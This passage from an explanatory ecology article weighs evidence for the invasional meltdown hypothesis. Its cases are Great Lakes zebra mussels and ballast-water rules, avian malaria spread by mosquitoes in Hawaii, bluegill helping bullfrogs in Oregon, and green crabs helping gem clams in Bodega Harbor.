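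The counts for single decades are less dramatic. Biologists recorded 15 new species in the 1960s, 17 in the 1970s, and 15 in each of the next two decades. The recorded rate stayed high but didn't climb, even as the number of invaders already in the lakes grew, and it didn't jump in the decade after the mussels arrived in the late 1980s. A defender of the meltdown hypothesis could answer that new rules on ballast water should have lowered the count in the 1990s, so something must have kept it up. But the rules were later found to have a large gap.

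Colonization pressure is the rival explanation, and Ricciardi estimated it from the tonnage of cargo ships on the lakes. Tonnage explained 62% of the variation in the number of invaders per decade. Oddly, it explained less (43%) when he included only species that had probably come by ship. He suggested that invaders might be helping one another regardless of how they arrived, which would make the total correlate more closely with shipping. But as shipping grew, trade also began to connect the lakes to more parts of the world, which could produce the same pattern. He conceded that he couldn't use the data to separate facilitation from the effect of more introductions.

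### One very influential mussel

A decade later, DeVanna, Bodamer and colleagues (2011) proposed a simpler explanation in *An alternative hypothesis to invasional meltdown in the Laurentian Great Lakes region*. They argued that the mussels had changed the lake bed in ways that helped many species, and that this wasn't a meltdown.

Their argument starts from Ricciardi's own list, in which the mussels take part in all three mutualisms and 8 of the 14 commensalisms. Ricciardi and Simberloff replied in 2025 that the original definition allows a single invader to provide most of the help, and they now offer the mussels as an example of a keystone facilitator. They are right about the definition, but one helper whose influence has stopped growing can't keep the rate of invasion climbing by itself.

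DeVanna and colleagues also argued that the mussels help native species about as often as invaders. They gathered 15 studies that measured populations of bottom-dwelling invertebrates or water plants with and without live mussels. When studies of the same species disagreed, the team split that species' score between the outcomes.

| Change in population where mussels were present | 101 native invertebrates | 7 introduced invertebrates |
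|---|---|---|
| Increase | 33% | 58% |
| No change | 53% | 28% |
| Decrease | 14% | 14% |

The difference between the columns wasn't statistically significant, but with only seven introduced species, the test could have detected only a very large difference. The introduced animals also increased more often, so the nonsignificant result is weak evidence that the mussels help both groups equally. Glon (2017) later reported an experiment in which mussels increased the growth and activity of rusty crayfish, an invader, but not of virile crayfish, which are native to the region.

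Ricciardi and Simberloff didn't dispute the numbers. They replied that an animal that rebuilds the lake bed will naturally help some natives, and that this matters only if those natives then hold invaders back. They saw little sign of that in the lakes. This seems fair, since helping natives can also help invaders. Clearer water favors *Cladophora*, a native alga, and an introduced red alga grows on *Cladophora*. However, the study they cite for the red alga dates from 1982, before the mussels arrived, so more *Cladophora* may have given the red alga more places to grow, but it didn't let a new species in.

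The review by DeVanna and colleagues weakened the case for the three mutualisms. The two studies they used for the faucet snail found no change in its numbers where mussels were present. Results for Eurasian watermilfoil were evenly split between increase, no change and decrease. Only the third partner, curly pondweed, clearly increased, and that result came from one study.

They were also skeptical that the mussels had helped introduced fish. Ricciardi had listed five introduced fish that eat mussels or mussel larvae, but only the round goby had clearly increased since the mussels arrived. Alewife and rainbow smelt had declined, while common carp and tubenose goby had held steady. Many other things changed in the lakes over the same years, so the declines don't prove that mussels are useless as food. But they do show that a fish can eat mussels or their larvae (claim 1) without its population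 growing (claim 2).

### Do the helped species help others?

For claim 5, the most important part of the dispute is whether the species helped by the mussels went on to help further invaders. DeVanna and colleagues found almost no sign that they had. Their one possible example was two parasites that live on round gobies, and a later survey of gobies in the lakes failed to find one of the two.

They also compared arrival dates, since one species can help another to establish only if it arrives first. Among 68 pairs from Ricciardi's list, the supposed helper arrived first in 36 and second in 32, which is close to what chance would produce. If the discovery dates reflect the true order of arrival, this rules out help with establishment in nearly half of the pairs. The later arrival could still have helped the other species to grow or spread, as the scale insects apparently did for the yellow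 crazy ants.

In their reply, Ricciardi and Simberloff conceded that the lakes offer few definite cases of a species that needed an earlier invader to establish itself, and that help over several steps is not well documented. They did offer one example, which began with the sea lamprey, a parasitic fish from the Atlantic that contributed to a massive decline of lake trout, the native top predator. With fewer trout to eat them, alewives, small introduced fish that feed on plankton, established themselves and then multiplied. The alewives reduced the numbers of native plankton-eaters and, in Lake Michigan, became the main food of Chinook salmon, an introduced predator.

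Lampreys, alewives and salmon do form a chain of three invaders (claim 4), but some of its links are weaker than others. Overfishing had already reduced the lakes' fish stocks before the lampreys reduced them further, according to the U.S. Geological Survey article *Invasive species control and management* (2022). Fisheries agencies deliberately stocked the salmon, so the alewives helped the salmon persist in the lakes rather than enter them. Ricciardi's 2001 list also includes lampreys preying on Chinook salmon, so the first species in the chain directly harms the last.

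The mussels also played no part in it, since lampreys were suppressing the trout in the 1940s and 1950s, decades before the first zebra mussel arrived. The example shows that help has passed from one invader to the next in the lakes, but not that the species the mussels helped have gone on to help others.

The round goby may be a better candidate. On mussel beds in the Great Lakes, *Echinogammarus* rapidly replaced another amphipod, *Gammarus fasciatus*, but this hadn't happened in parts of the St. Lawrence River where gobies were still new. Kestrup and Ricciardi (2009) hypothesized that gobies help *Echinogammarus* replace *Gammarus* by eating more of the latter. The mussels would then have helped the goby, which in turn would have helped another Ponto-Caspian species. Even if this is correct, it didn't increase the number of invaders, because *Echinogammarus* was already established. Ricciardi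 also lists the amphipod it replaced as introduced.

DeVanna and colleagues therefore have the better case on the rate of invasion, and Ricciardi and Simberloff on what happens to invaders once they are established. The 2025 review comes close to this view, attributing the rate of invasion in the lakes largely to changes in transport and saying that meltdown "plausibly contributed" to the spread and growth of many of the species.

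### What happened when ships had to flush their tanks

A change in shipping rules provided something close to an experiment. In 1989, Canada introduced voluntary guidelines asking inbound ships to exchange their ballast water for salt water in mid-ocean, and the United States made this mandatory in 1993. The exchange was meant to wash out or kill freshwater animals, and any marine animals the ship took on weren't expected to reproduce in the lakes.

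New freshwater species kept appearing for more than a decade. As The Conversation explains, most ships entering the Seaway declared that they had no ballast to pump out, which exempted them. But their "empty" tanks held an average of 47 tonnes of leftover water and 15 tonnes of sediment, both containing living animals. After unloading at one port, these ships took on lake water, which mixed with the residue, and then discharged the mixture at the next port. Canada ended this exemption in 2006 by requiring all ocean-going ships to flush their tanks with seawater, and the United States did the same in 2008. Inspectors check every ship for compliance.

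Ricciardi and MacIsaac (2022), in *Vector control reduces the rate of species invasion*, compared the number of newly discovered species before and after:

| Period | Ballast rules | Newly discovered invaders |
|---|---|---|
| 1981–1993 | Largely unregulated | 19 |
| 1994–2006 | Partial | 26 |
| 2007–2019 | Strict | 4 |

The rate of discovery fell by 85%, to its lowest level in two centuries. Changes in water temperature, ship traffic and how hard biologists searched couldn't explain the drop. Sampling of ballast tanks also showed that flushing greatly reduced the number of organisms and species inside. Since a new species can go unnoticed for years, some of the last four may have arrived before the rules changed.

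This result refutes the most literal reading of meltdown, in which invaders already in the lakes keep the number of new ones climbing whatever people do. It is much weaker evidence about whether resident invaders help new arrivals establish. In the toy model from the first section, about 2.1 species establish in the fifth decade if residents help and 1 if they don't. Cutting arrivals by 85% lowers both figures by 85%, to about 0.3 and 0.15.

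Species that arrive by routes other than ballast water offer a slightly better test, because flushing ballast tanks doesn't affect them. Since 1959, roughly a third of invaders have come by these other routes, such as bait buckets, aquarium releases and fish farms. A third of the 26 species found in 1994–2006 is about nine. If the lakes were becoming steadily easier to invade, at least nine more species should have arrived by these routes by 2019, but biologists found only four from all sources combined. The numbers are small, and the share that came by other routes may have been lower than a third in those years. Public education and bans on selling certain species may also have reduced these introductions. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that invaders in general strongly help each other.

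The species already in the lakes continue to spread and interact, so fewer new arrivals don't mean less harm. Michigan Sea Grant's *State of the Great Lakes 2022 reports* rates Lakes Michigan, Huron and Ontario "poor" for their mussels, Erie "fair" and only Superior "good". In Lake Michigan, quagga mussels have been replacing zebra mussels since 1997. *Diporeia*, a native amphipod that many fish ate, declined as mussels spread. Lake whitefish switched to eating mussels and snails, and now grow more slowly because about half of a mussel is indigestible shell.

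### A forecast for Great Britain

Ponto-Caspian species have also been moving west across Europe. Gallardo and Aldridge (2015), in *Is Great Britain heading for a Ponto-Caspian invasional meltdown?*, assessed 23 of them. At least 14 were already well established in the Rhine estuary and Dutch ports, and four had recently become established in Great Britain. Statistical models suggested that four more, including *Echinogammarus*, had probably arrived unnoticed. Gallardo and Aldridge found that the combined risk was highest in southeast England and wrote that Great Britain might be "on the brink of invasional meltdown".

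Biologists had just confirmed one of the expected invaders, the quagga mussel, in the Wraysbury River near Heathrow airport when the University of Cambridge announced the research in October 2014. This supports the forecast of arrivals but isn't yet evidence of meltdown, because a busy shipping route from infested ports would bring the same species across whether or not they help each other.

Gallardo and Aldridge blurred this distinction in their forecast. They mapped where conditions would suit many of the species at once, and treated the cumulative risk of invasion as the risk of meltdown. Their evidence that the species help each other comes from a review of earlier studies, in which 76% of the reported interactions among Ponto-Caspian invaders were positive or neutral. That figure includes neutral interactions, which help neither species, so it shows that these animals can live together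 but not how often they help each other.

Zebra mussels have lived in Britain since 1824, but the four other Ponto-Caspian species that Gallardo and Aldridge list arrived only recently. This gap of most of two centuries suggests that mussel beds alone were not enough to bring them in. A more obvious explanation is that so many Ponto-Caspian species now live in ports just across the North Sea.

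## Hawaii: mosquitoes, pigs and birds in the spread of avian malaria

Each case of avian malaria in Hawaii requires two invaders, a parasite and the mosquito that carries it. Zebra mussels, by contrast, would have changed the Great Lakes even if no other invader had followed them. Biologists suspect that introduced pigs and birds also help to spread the disease in Hawaii.

The main victims are the honeycreepers, a group of small forest birds that live only in Hawaii. *In the War On Mosquitos, Bird Advocates Shift Their Game Plan* (Greenaway, 2026) reports that the islands once had between 50 and 60 honeycreeper species and now have 17. Malaria caused part of this decline, but people also cleared or altered much of the birds' habitat and introduced animals that harm them.

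### From bird to mosquito to bird

The parasite, *Plasmodium relictum*, is a single-celled relative of the parasites that cause human malaria. In Hawaii, the southern house mosquito carries it. When a female mosquito bites an infected bird, she swallows parasites with the blood. The parasites develop in her gut and spread through her body to her salivary glands. She can then infect the next bird she bites, and the parasites multiply in its red blood cells.

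*Is Avian Malaria Playing a Role in Native Bird Declines*, a study from New Zealand, describes two phases of infection. In the acute phase, the blood contains many parasites, and the bird may become lethargic, stop gaining weight or die. A bird that survives enters a chronic phase, which can last for years and involves few parasites and mild effects.

Hawaiian birds probably evolved for millions of years without malaria, and most honeycreepers have little resistance to it. Malaria kills 90% of infected ʻiʻiwi, or scarlet honeycreepers, according to Maui Now's *Study: Nearly all forest birds can spread deadly avian malaria* (2026). It also kills some ʻapapane and Hawaiʻi ʻamakihi, two other honeycreepers, but many survive and seem to carry the parasite for life.

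### Who arrived first

Polynesian settlers brought pigs to Hawaii centuries before mosquitoes arrived. The southern house mosquito presumably first came ashore in 1826 at Lahaina, on Maui, according to *Transcriptional response of individual Hawaiian Culex quinquefasciatus mosquitoes*. More introductions followed, and the mosquito was widespread by the late 1800s.

Researchers discovered the parasite much later, in the blood of native birds in the late 1930s, and confirmed only in the 1950s that it was killing them, according to *Transcriptome assembly and differential gene expression of the invasive avian malaria parasite*. It may have been present for some time before anyone looked.

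Nobody knows how the avian malaria parasite reached Hawaii. *Management of avian malaria in populations of high conservation concern* gives two ways it can enter a new place: in migrating birds, or in foreign songbirds that people release. The second route is plausible because more than 50 introduced bird species now live in Hawaii. Migrating birds were visiting the islands long before mosquitoes arrived in 1826, but any parasites they carried then would have died out with them because there were no mosquitoes to infect other birds.

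The parasite's invasion is therefore a secondary invasion in O'Loughlin and Green's strict sense, because it depended completely on an earlier invader, the mosquito. The mosquito didn't need the parasite to live in Hawaii. Without the parasite, it could still spread avian pox, but it couldn't cause malaria. Pigs and introduced birds can't give a honeycreeper malaria either unless the mosquito and the parasite are both present.

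This is also a clear case of synergy, because the parasite and the mosquito have a far larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects. Alone, the parasite would kill almost no honeycreepers and the mosquito would cause no malaria deaths. On Christmas Island, researchers would have needed extra comparisons to show synergy between the ants and scale insects, but in Hawaii it follows from the parasite's life cycle. The same would be true of any introduced disease with an introduced carrier, so we can learn little from it about how often other kinds of invaders help each other.

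### Do pigs breed mosquitoes?

Mosquito larvae live in still water, which can be scarce on steep volcanic slopes with porous soil. Feral pigs create pools by knocking over native tree ferns and eating the starchy core of the trunk, leaving a trough that fills with rain. They also dig muddy wallows. *Genetic Insights Into Human‐Driven Hybridization, Cultural Shifts, and Ecological Consequences* describes these wallows as rich in nutrients and says they contributed to the extinction of several native birds by supporting the mosquito.

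Claim 1 on the list in the first section is that mosquito larvae can grow in water the pigs leave behind. Claim 2 also requires the pigs to increase the number of mosquitoes, which they do only where a shortage of water was limiting that number.

Two sites in Hawaii Volcanoes National Park, both with pig control, give mixed evidence. *Environmental and geographical factors influence the occurrence and abundance*, a survey of mosquitoes at different elevations, found few at the first site, Crater Rim, which had no natural or pig-made pools where larvae could live. Most of the mosquitoes there were caught in traps designed to attract females ready to lay eggs, as you would expect if they had few other places to lay. But Crater Rim is also drier than the other sites at middle elevations, so the low numbers may have had little to do with pigs.

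The second site had more mosquitoes than anywhere else in the survey. Conservation workers had put out water tanks and containers there for weed control and for native damselflies, and mosquitoes bred in them. Pigs are therefore only one of several sources of standing water, and a few containers can provide more breeding habitat than pigs do. A better test would count larvae in fenced and unfenced forest with the same rainfall, before and after workers removed the pigs.

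Computer simulations in *Mitigating Future Avian Malaria Threats to Hawaiian Forest Birds from Climate Change* suggest that the value of controlling pigs depends on elevation. At middle elevations, the climate already suits mosquitoes and natural cavities hold enough water for their larvae, so ʻiʻiwi probably died out in the simulations even with pig control. In high forest, where cold already limits the mosquitoes, removing pigs maintained both ʻiʻiwi and ʻamakihi under moderate warming. Under stronger warming, it still helped the ʻamakihi but couldn't reverse the decline of the ʻiʻiwi.

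The same model includes *Aedes japonicus*, an invasive Asian mosquito whose larvae compete with those of the southern house mosquito and lower their survival. Introduced species can therefore hinder the spread of avian malaria as well as help it.

### Which birds keep the parasite going?

Avian malaria spreads even in places where every bird is introduced. Biologists long thought that native birds were the main source of infection for mosquitoes, because native birds carried more parasites in their blood than the few introduced species tested. Seidl, Parise and colleagues (2026), in *Variation in pathogen load and the pathogen load–infectiousness relationship*, set out to explain how malaria spreads without native birds.

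The researchers first let 820 mosquitoes feed on infected canaries. The share of the canaries' red blood cells that contained parasites ranged from about five in a million to more than half. The researchers kept the mosquitoes at four temperatures, then dissected them to see whether the parasite had spread beyond the gut, a sign that a mosquito could probably pass it on. At 24°C, ten days after feeding, a 100,000-fold increase in the bird's parasites raised the share of mosquitoes in which the parasite had spread only from 18% to 44%. Birds with very few parasites could therefore still infect many mosquitoes.

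The team then tested 4,218 blood samples from wild birds on four islands. On average, native species had eight times as many parasites in their blood as introduced ones. But because infectiousness rises slowly with parasite numbers, the team estimated that about 24% of mosquitoes would develop spreading infections after biting an infected native bird, compared with 20% for an introduced bird.

Chronic infections contribute most to the spread of avian malaria. ʻApapane and ʻamakihi were less than twice as infectious in the acute phase as in the chronic phase, but the chronic phase lasted at least 13 times as long. Over its lifetime, a surviving bird would infect roughly 9 to 14 times as many mosquitoes in the chronic phase as in the acute phase, so a bird that tolerates malaria can spread it more than one that quickly dies of it.

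Transmission also depends heavily on how often mosquitoes bite each species. Seidl and colleagues counted birds at 11 sites on Hawaiʻi Island and estimated what share of transmission came from each species. The house finch, an introduced bird, made up only 3% of the birds at the nine sites where it was present but accounted for an average of 30% of transmission. The warbling white-eye, also introduced, made up 34% of the birds but accounted for 9% of transmission. The two species differ so much because a bird that mosquitoes bite often is more likely both to catch the parasite and to pass it on.

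The researchers inferred how often mosquitoes bit each bird species from the share of that species that was infected, rather than by identifying the blood the mosquitoes had drunk. This assumes that all species catch malaria equally easily. If house finches catch it more easily than other birds, mosquitoes may not bite them as often as the estimate implies. The estimates of infectiousness also assume that a wild bird infects mosquitoes about as readily as a canary with the same number of parasites.

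Different birds sustain the parasite in different places. House finches were the most important species at five of the sites, but ʻapapane and ʻamakihi were more important where finches were rare or absent. Removing all the finches wouldn't end transmission in forest with plenty of those native birds, and mosquitoes that would have bitten a finch might bite a honeycreeper instead. In forest with only introduced birds, those birds sustain malaria and may prevent honeycreepers from returning. Across the islands, the team found the parasite at 63 of the 64 sites where it sampled more than eight birds.

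### The forest above the mosquitoes

Cold protects honeycreepers in the high forest by keeping mosquitoes scarce and slowing the parasite inside them. In the canary experiment, 39% of mosquitoes kept at 28°C had spreading infections eight days after feeding, compared with 29% after 18 days at 20°C. Southern house mosquitoes live about ten days on average in the wild, so in cool forest most die before they can infect another bird.

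*Modeling Future Conservation of Hawaiian Honeycreepers by Mosquito Management* describes the resulting gradient on each mountain. Malaria is always present and spreads rapidly in warm lowland forest, comes in seasonal epidemics at middle elevations, and spreads little in high forest. India Today NE's *Millions of mosquitoes released from helicopters in Hawaii to save rare birds* puts the lower edge of the birds' refuge at 1,200 to 1,500 meters. Seidl and colleagues found the parasite in birds above 1,700 meters, but some of those birds may have caught it lower down.

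Air cools by roughly 6°C for each kilometer of elevation, so 1°C of warming moves the refuge's lower edge uphill by about 170 meters. Maui and Hawaiʻi Island have mountains above 3,000 meters, which leaves higher ground, though not all of it is forest. Kauaʻi's highest point is just under 1,600 meters, so the same warming would eliminate a refuge there that starts at 1,500 meters.

The Kauaʻi Forest Bird Recovery Project says that the island's high plateau was once too cold for mosquitoes, but they now transmit avian malaria there. The ʻakikiki, a honeycreeper found only on Kauaʻi, fell from 450 birds in 2018 to five in 2023 and is now extinct in the wild. Maui Now's *Avian malaria linked to loss of ʻakikiki in wild, new research says* (2026) reports research connecting the loss to malaria.

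Other species are also declining. In Hawaiʻi Public Radio's *Native birds suffer dramatic decline on Kauaʻi* (2026), Lisa Crampton, who manages the recovery project, estimated that the island's ʻamakihi and ʻanianiau had each fallen from thousands of birds in 2023 to hundreds. Conservationists are considering moving ʻanianiau to mosquito-free forest on Maui or Hawaiʻi Island.

A warmer climate explains the recent acceleration in these losses better than help from additional invaders does, although a graph of the losses would look like a meltdown. The mosquito and the parasite have both been in Hawaii since the late 1930s or earlier, and warming lets them live higher up.

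### Mostly one-way help

The invaders in this system help one another in several ways, but few of them get anything back:

| Helper | Species helped | Kind of help | Is the help essential? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southern house mosquito | Malaria parasite | Carries it between birds | Yes |
| Introduced birds | Malaria parasite | Serve as hosts | Only where tolerant native birds are scarce |
| Introduced birds | Southern house mosquito | Supply blood | Probably not where native birds are common |
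| Feral pigs | Southern house mosquito | Make pools for larvae | Not where other water is available |

The parasite might benefit the introduced birds by killing honeycreepers that compete with them for food. To show this, researchers would need to find that finches or white-eyes increased after honeycreepers died out, and that the lack of competition caused the increase. The pigs probably do not benefit in return, since neither mosquitoes nor malaria helps them in any obvious way.

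Avian malaria therefore supports claim 4, because several invaders contribute to one chain of harm, but gives little support to claim 3, that invaders help each other. Native species are also part of the chain. A chronically infected ʻapapane helps the introduced parasite survive, and the parasite may then kill an ʻiʻiwi.

The case gives even less support to claim 5 on the number of invaders. The mosquito allowed one more species, the malaria parasite, to establish, and nothing suggests that the parasite has helped others do the same. Pigs spread the seeds of invasive plants, but they would do that without malaria.

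### Breeding out the mosquito

The mosquito transmits every case of avian malaria, so removing it should protect the birds whichever species hosts the parasite. Birds, Not Mosquitoes, a coalition of government agencies and conservation groups, has tried to do this by releasing male mosquitoes, which don't bite. The males carry a strain of *Wolbachia*, a bacterium that lives inside many insects, that is incompatible with the wild females' strain. When a released male mates with a wild female, her eggs don't hatch, and because females mate only once, she has no offspring.

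Scientists call this the incompatible insect technique. It has worked elsewhere against mosquitoes that spread human diseases. Reason's *Google Aims to Debug California and Florida by Releasing 64 Million Mosquitoes* (2026) reports that three years of releases in Fresno, California, cut the number of biting females of another mosquito species by more than 95% at peak season. *Suppression of Mosquitoes on East Maui* (2022), an environmental assessment by Hawaii's Department of Land and Natural Resources, projected a reduction of "perhaps 90%".

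The number of released males needed depends on how fast the wild mosquitoes breed. If released males outnumber wild ones nine to one and compete equally well for mates, only one mating in ten produces young. A population that would have grown fivefold in a generation then halves, but one that would have grown twentyfold still doubles. If a warm year brings more wild mosquitoes and the releases stay the same size, the ratio of released to wild males also falls.

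Even cutting mosquitoes by 90% wouldn't stop malaria everywhere. In the formula that Seidl and colleagues use, the number of birds that one infected bird goes on to infect is proportional to the number of mosquitoes per bird. If one infected bird initially infected 5 others in a cool forest and 30 in a warm one (both figures are invented), the cut would lower those numbers to 0.5 and 3. The disease would gradually die out in the cool forest but keep spreading in the warm one. Chronically infected birds would also remain a source of infection for years, so managers would have to keep mosquito numbers down for a long time.

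The coalition began small pilot releases in the fall of 2023. By June 2024, helicopters were dropping 250,000 male mosquitoes a week and had released 10 million, India Today NE reported. The first releases meant to suppress mosquitoes on Kauaʻi began on the Alakaʻi Plateau in February 2025, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Program begins releasing mosquitoes on Kauai to protect endangered honeycreepers* (2025). That April, a state appeals court rejected an environmental group's attempt to stop the Maui releases, NY1's *Appeals court sides with state on mosquito release* (2025) reported.

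Results so far are discouraging. On Kauaʻi, field workers saw mosquito numbers rise and bird numbers fall after the releases began. The releases didn't prevent the birds' decline across the island, though they may have slowed it where the males were dropped. Crews had also been spraying part of the plateau with Bti, a bacterial product that kills mosquito larvae, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of the males.

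To measure that effect, the coalition's scientists planned to compare birds in treated and untreated areas, using methods they set out in USGS's *A monitoring framework to assess forest bird population response* (2025). In November 2026, three years after the first releases and after more than $49 million in federal funding, Greenaway described the way forward as "less clear". The following month, an update on The Wolbachia Project's podcast page *Episode 2* (2026) reported that the coalition had paused its use of the technique in Hawaii, but gave no reason. Surviving wild mosquitoes can recover during a pause because the released males leave no offspring to keep suppressing the population.

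## Bullfrogs and gem clams: help through the loss of a native species

Hawaii's mosquitoes help the malaria parasite by carrying it from bird to bird. An invader can also help another indirectly, by reducing a native species that was holding the other back. The giant African snail benefited this way on Christmas Island, where ants killed the crabs that ate it. Two smaller experiments tested this kind of help, one on frogs in Oregon ponds and one on clams in a Californian harbor.

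### Sunfish, dragonflies and bullfrogs

The American bullfrog and the bluegill, a kind of sunfish, are native to eastern North America, and people brought both to Oregon. Young dragonflies there, called nymphs, live underwater and hunt tadpoles.

In a replicated field experiment, Adams, Pearl and Bury (2003, *Indirect facilitation of an anuran invasion by non-native fishes*) exposed bullfrog tadpoles to native dragonfly nymphs, with and without sunfish. No tadpoles survived without the fish, but when fish were present there were fewer nymphs and some tadpoles lived. This was the first experimental evidence of one introduced vertebrate helping another.

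Bluegill mostly don't eat bullfrog tadpoles, and *Direct and Indirect Effects of Predators on Two Anuran Species*, a study of bullfrogs and green frogs, suggests why. In laboratory trials, bluegill preferred green frog tadpoles because bullfrog tadpoles are more noxious. But bullfrog tadpoles are more active than green frog tadpoles, which makes them easier prey for dragonfly nymphs and tiger salamanders. Bluegill therefore help bullfrogs in two ways, by eating their predators and by eating a frog that competes with them.

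This fits the mechanism that Ricciardi and Simberloff call coevolved species assembly, in which introductions reunite species that evolved together. The bullfrog arrived in Oregon with a defense against bluegill but not against dragonfly nymphs, so adding bluegill, a predator from its native range, made the ponds safer for it.

Adams and his colleagues also surveyed ponds and found that the best predictors of bullfrog numbers were the presence of introduced fish and the shape of the pond floor. On its own, the survey would be weak evidence that the fish help bullfrogs, because deep, permanent ponds could suit both animals without either helping the other. Fish need water all year, and bullfrog tadpoles often take more than one summer to develop. The experiment makes it less likely that these shared habitat needs fully explain the correlation.

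Together, the experiment and the survey are good evidence for claim 2, that the help raises a population. Higher survival early in life doesn't always produce more adults, but a pond where no tadpoles survive can't produce any frogs. It remains uncertain how often dragonfly nymphs are as deadly in ordinary ponds as they were in the experiment.

The damage that followed is less clear. The Oregonian's *Bullfrogs reap the benefits of bluegill dietary preference* (2003) described bullfrogs as pushing out some native frogs. But a long-term study by Rowe, Duarte and colleagues (2019), summarized by USGS, found that neither bullfrogs nor introduced fish seemed to be driving declines in native amphibians. Together they did make red-legged frogs less likely to persist in a pond, though plant cover, surrounding forest and drought may have mattered more. One invader can gain a lot from another without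 the two having a large combined impact.

### Green crabs and gem clams

The eastern gem clam is white and barely half a centimeter across. It came to the West Coast in oyster shipments in the late 1800s and later spread to Bodega Harbor, a small inlet north of San Francisco. UC Davis, which has a marine laboratory on the harbor, dates its arrival there to about 1960. The first record in the *Species Regional Summary* from NEMESIS, a database of introduced marine species, is from 1974.

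Edwin Grosholz, an ecologist at the university, describes the gem clam in *Ecological Impacts of the European Green Crab* (2009) as confined to one site in the harbor for more than 40 years. The dates above imply a shorter period, 19 to 33 years, before the European green crab arrived in 1993. Even so, the clam had plenty of time to spread before then but didn't.

Two species of small native clam, both in the genus *Nutricola*, dominated the mud. Grosholz, Ruiz and colleagues (2000), in *The Impacts of a Nonindigenous Marine Predator in a California Bay*, counted them before and after the crab's arrival. At the main site, cores of mud 10 centimeters across held an average of 123 native clams before the invasion and 26 in the first three years after it. But by 1996, numbers in parts of two other sites had returned to or exceeded their 1994 level. Grosholz later used counts that ran into the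 early 2000s to estimate an overall decline of more than 90%.

As the native clams declined, gem clams spread throughout the harbor. According to NEMESIS, they increased roughly a hundredfold.

### Separating predation from competition

The time series shows the order of events but not the cause. Grosholz (2005), in *Recent biological invasion may hasten invasional meltdown by accelerating historical introductions*, proposed that the crab had removed the gem clam's competitors. If so, the crabs must eat more native clams than gem clams, and the native clams must have been keeping gem clam numbers down. He tested these two conditions separately.

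In laboratory feeding trials, crabs preferred the native clams by two to one, apparently because those clams are larger. An earlier trial supports this explanation: when Grosholz and colleagues offered crabs both native species in three sizes, the crabs strongly preferred bigger clams but showed no preference between the species.

Eating the biggest clams also harms the natives more than you would expect from the number eaten. Native *Nutricola* clams mature as males and become females as they grow, so a crab that picks out the largest removes breeding females, whereas large gem clams include both sexes.

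For the second part, Grosholz measured how fast gem clams grew in different company. At the densities found before the crab arrived, he compared three groups:

- 40 gem clams
- 80 gem clams
- 40 gem clams with 40 native clams

Science News' *Bivalve Takeover* reports that gem clams grew only half as fast among crowds of native clams (the third group) as in dense colonies of their own (the second group). Crowding alone can't explain the difference, because both groups had 80 clams sharing the space. A native clam therefore held a gem clam back more than another gem clam did.

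Grosholz then repeated the comparison at the lower densities found after the crabs had become common, keeping 10 or 20 gem clams either alone or with an equal number of natives. The natives made no clear difference. A biologist who ran only this second experiment would have wrongly concluded that competition had not helped keep the gem clam scarce for so long.

The condition for invasion in the first section shows how both results can be true. With one resident species, a rare newcomer increases only if αN < K. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a square meter could support 12,000 gem clams (K) and that each native clam limits them as much as 1.5 gem clams would (α). With 10,000 natives, αN is 15,000 and the gem clam can't increase. With 9,000 natives, αN is 13,500, which is still too high. Below 8,000 natives the gem clam can invade, and at 1,000 the natives use only an eighth of the capacity.

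A harmless species can therefore stay rare for decades and then, without changing itself, multiply once the native population falls below a threshold. O'Loughlin and Green would call the gem clam's increase a population release, since the clam was already in the harbor.

### Other explanations for the gem clam's rise

Weather does not appear to explain the changes in clam numbers. Grosholz and colleagues found no correlation between rainfall and native clam numbers across the whole period. Heavy rain in 1995 coincided with the native clams' decline, but many of the harbor's animals had also been scarce in 1990 and 1991, when rainfall was at its lowest since 1977. Grosholz also checked water and air temperatures and found nothing to explain the rise of the gem clam, according to Science News.

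*Nutricola* has no drifting larval stage, so its decline is unlikely to be due to repeated chance losses of drifting larvae, which can reduce other clam populations.

A harder problem comes from 1985, when so many young Dungeness crabs, a native species, entered the harbor that traps caught more than 4,000 a day. The native clams fell to less than one per core, far below their level after the green crab invaded. If losing the native clams were enough, the gem clam should have taken over then, but it stayed at its one site.

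The most likely explanation is that the Dungeness crabs didn't suppress the native clams for long enough to set off a gem clam boom. Dungeness crab numbers were back to normal within the year, whereas green crabs kept the gem clams' native competitors scarce for years, which apparently did set off the boom. The Dungeness crabs may also have been numerous enough to eat the gem clams.

The green crab's distribution raises another doubt. Jensen, McDonald and Armstrong reported in 2007 that adult green crabs occupied only limited parts of Bodega Harbor and two other bays, so they may not be able to reduce clams everywhere. But juvenile crabs also eat clams. In one laboratory trial, they ate an average of 145 out of 150 clams in 12 hours. Comparing clams in parts of the harbor with and without green crabs would help settle the matter. If the native clams had vanished equally from both, the crab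 would be an unlikely cause.

The evidence for each step is strong, and the time series connects them. But the time series comes from one harbor that the crab invaded once. An experiment that followed both kinds of clam for years in plots with and without crabs would be stronger evidence. Still, the crab explanation accounts for the timing, which clams declined, and why the gem clam had been rare, and none of the alternatives explains all three.

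### Why studies of pairs miss this kind of help

In both cases, species A harms native species N, and N harms species B, so A helps B. The sign of the indirect effect is the product of the signs along the chain, so two negative effects produce a positive one.

A also affects B directly, and this effect can run in the opposite direction. Green crabs eat gem clams, so a biologist who put just those two species in a tank would correctly record that the crab harms the clam, and might predict that more crabs would mean fewer gem clams. But in the harbor, losing competitors helped the clam more than being eaten hurt it. Ricciardi's tally of the Great Lakes left out indirect effects, so it would have classed such a pair as exploitation, with the clam as the loser.

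Testing every possible chain isn't practical. Ten invaders can affect each other directly in 90 ways, counting each direction separately. If any of 20 native species could link them, there are 1,800 possible chains, even counting only those with a single native. Some natives will matter only above a certain density, as the clams did. *Mutual Facilitation Among Invading Nuttall's Waterweed and Quagga Mussels* notes that researchers often neglect indirect help because it is hard to detect and measure.

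When an invader greatly reduces an abundant native, the species that native was suppressing will probably benefit, but it is harder to predict which species those will be. In Bodega Harbor, two groups of worms increased 70-fold and 100-fold after the native clams declined, and a small tube-building crustacean increased fourfold. Grosholz and colleagues suspected that these animals had also escaped competition with the clams, but hadn't tested this. In the Baltic Sea, an introduced crab reduced the bivalves on the seabed, yet the biomass of zebra mussels, which are also bivalves, doubled. *Novel crab predator causes marine ecosystem regime shift* describes this increase as an indirect effect of the crab.

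James Carlton, a marine biologist, told Science News that indirect benefits among invaders are "probably much more common than now documented". That is plausible because these benefits are hard to detect, but it's a guess about undocumented cases. Grosholz estimated that about 90% of introduced species do no obvious harm. If this holds in U.S. coastal waters, around 450 of the more than 500 species established there do no obvious harm for now. Many of them may be scarce because the water is too cold or they lack suitable food. If so, losing a native competitor wouldn't help them multiply.

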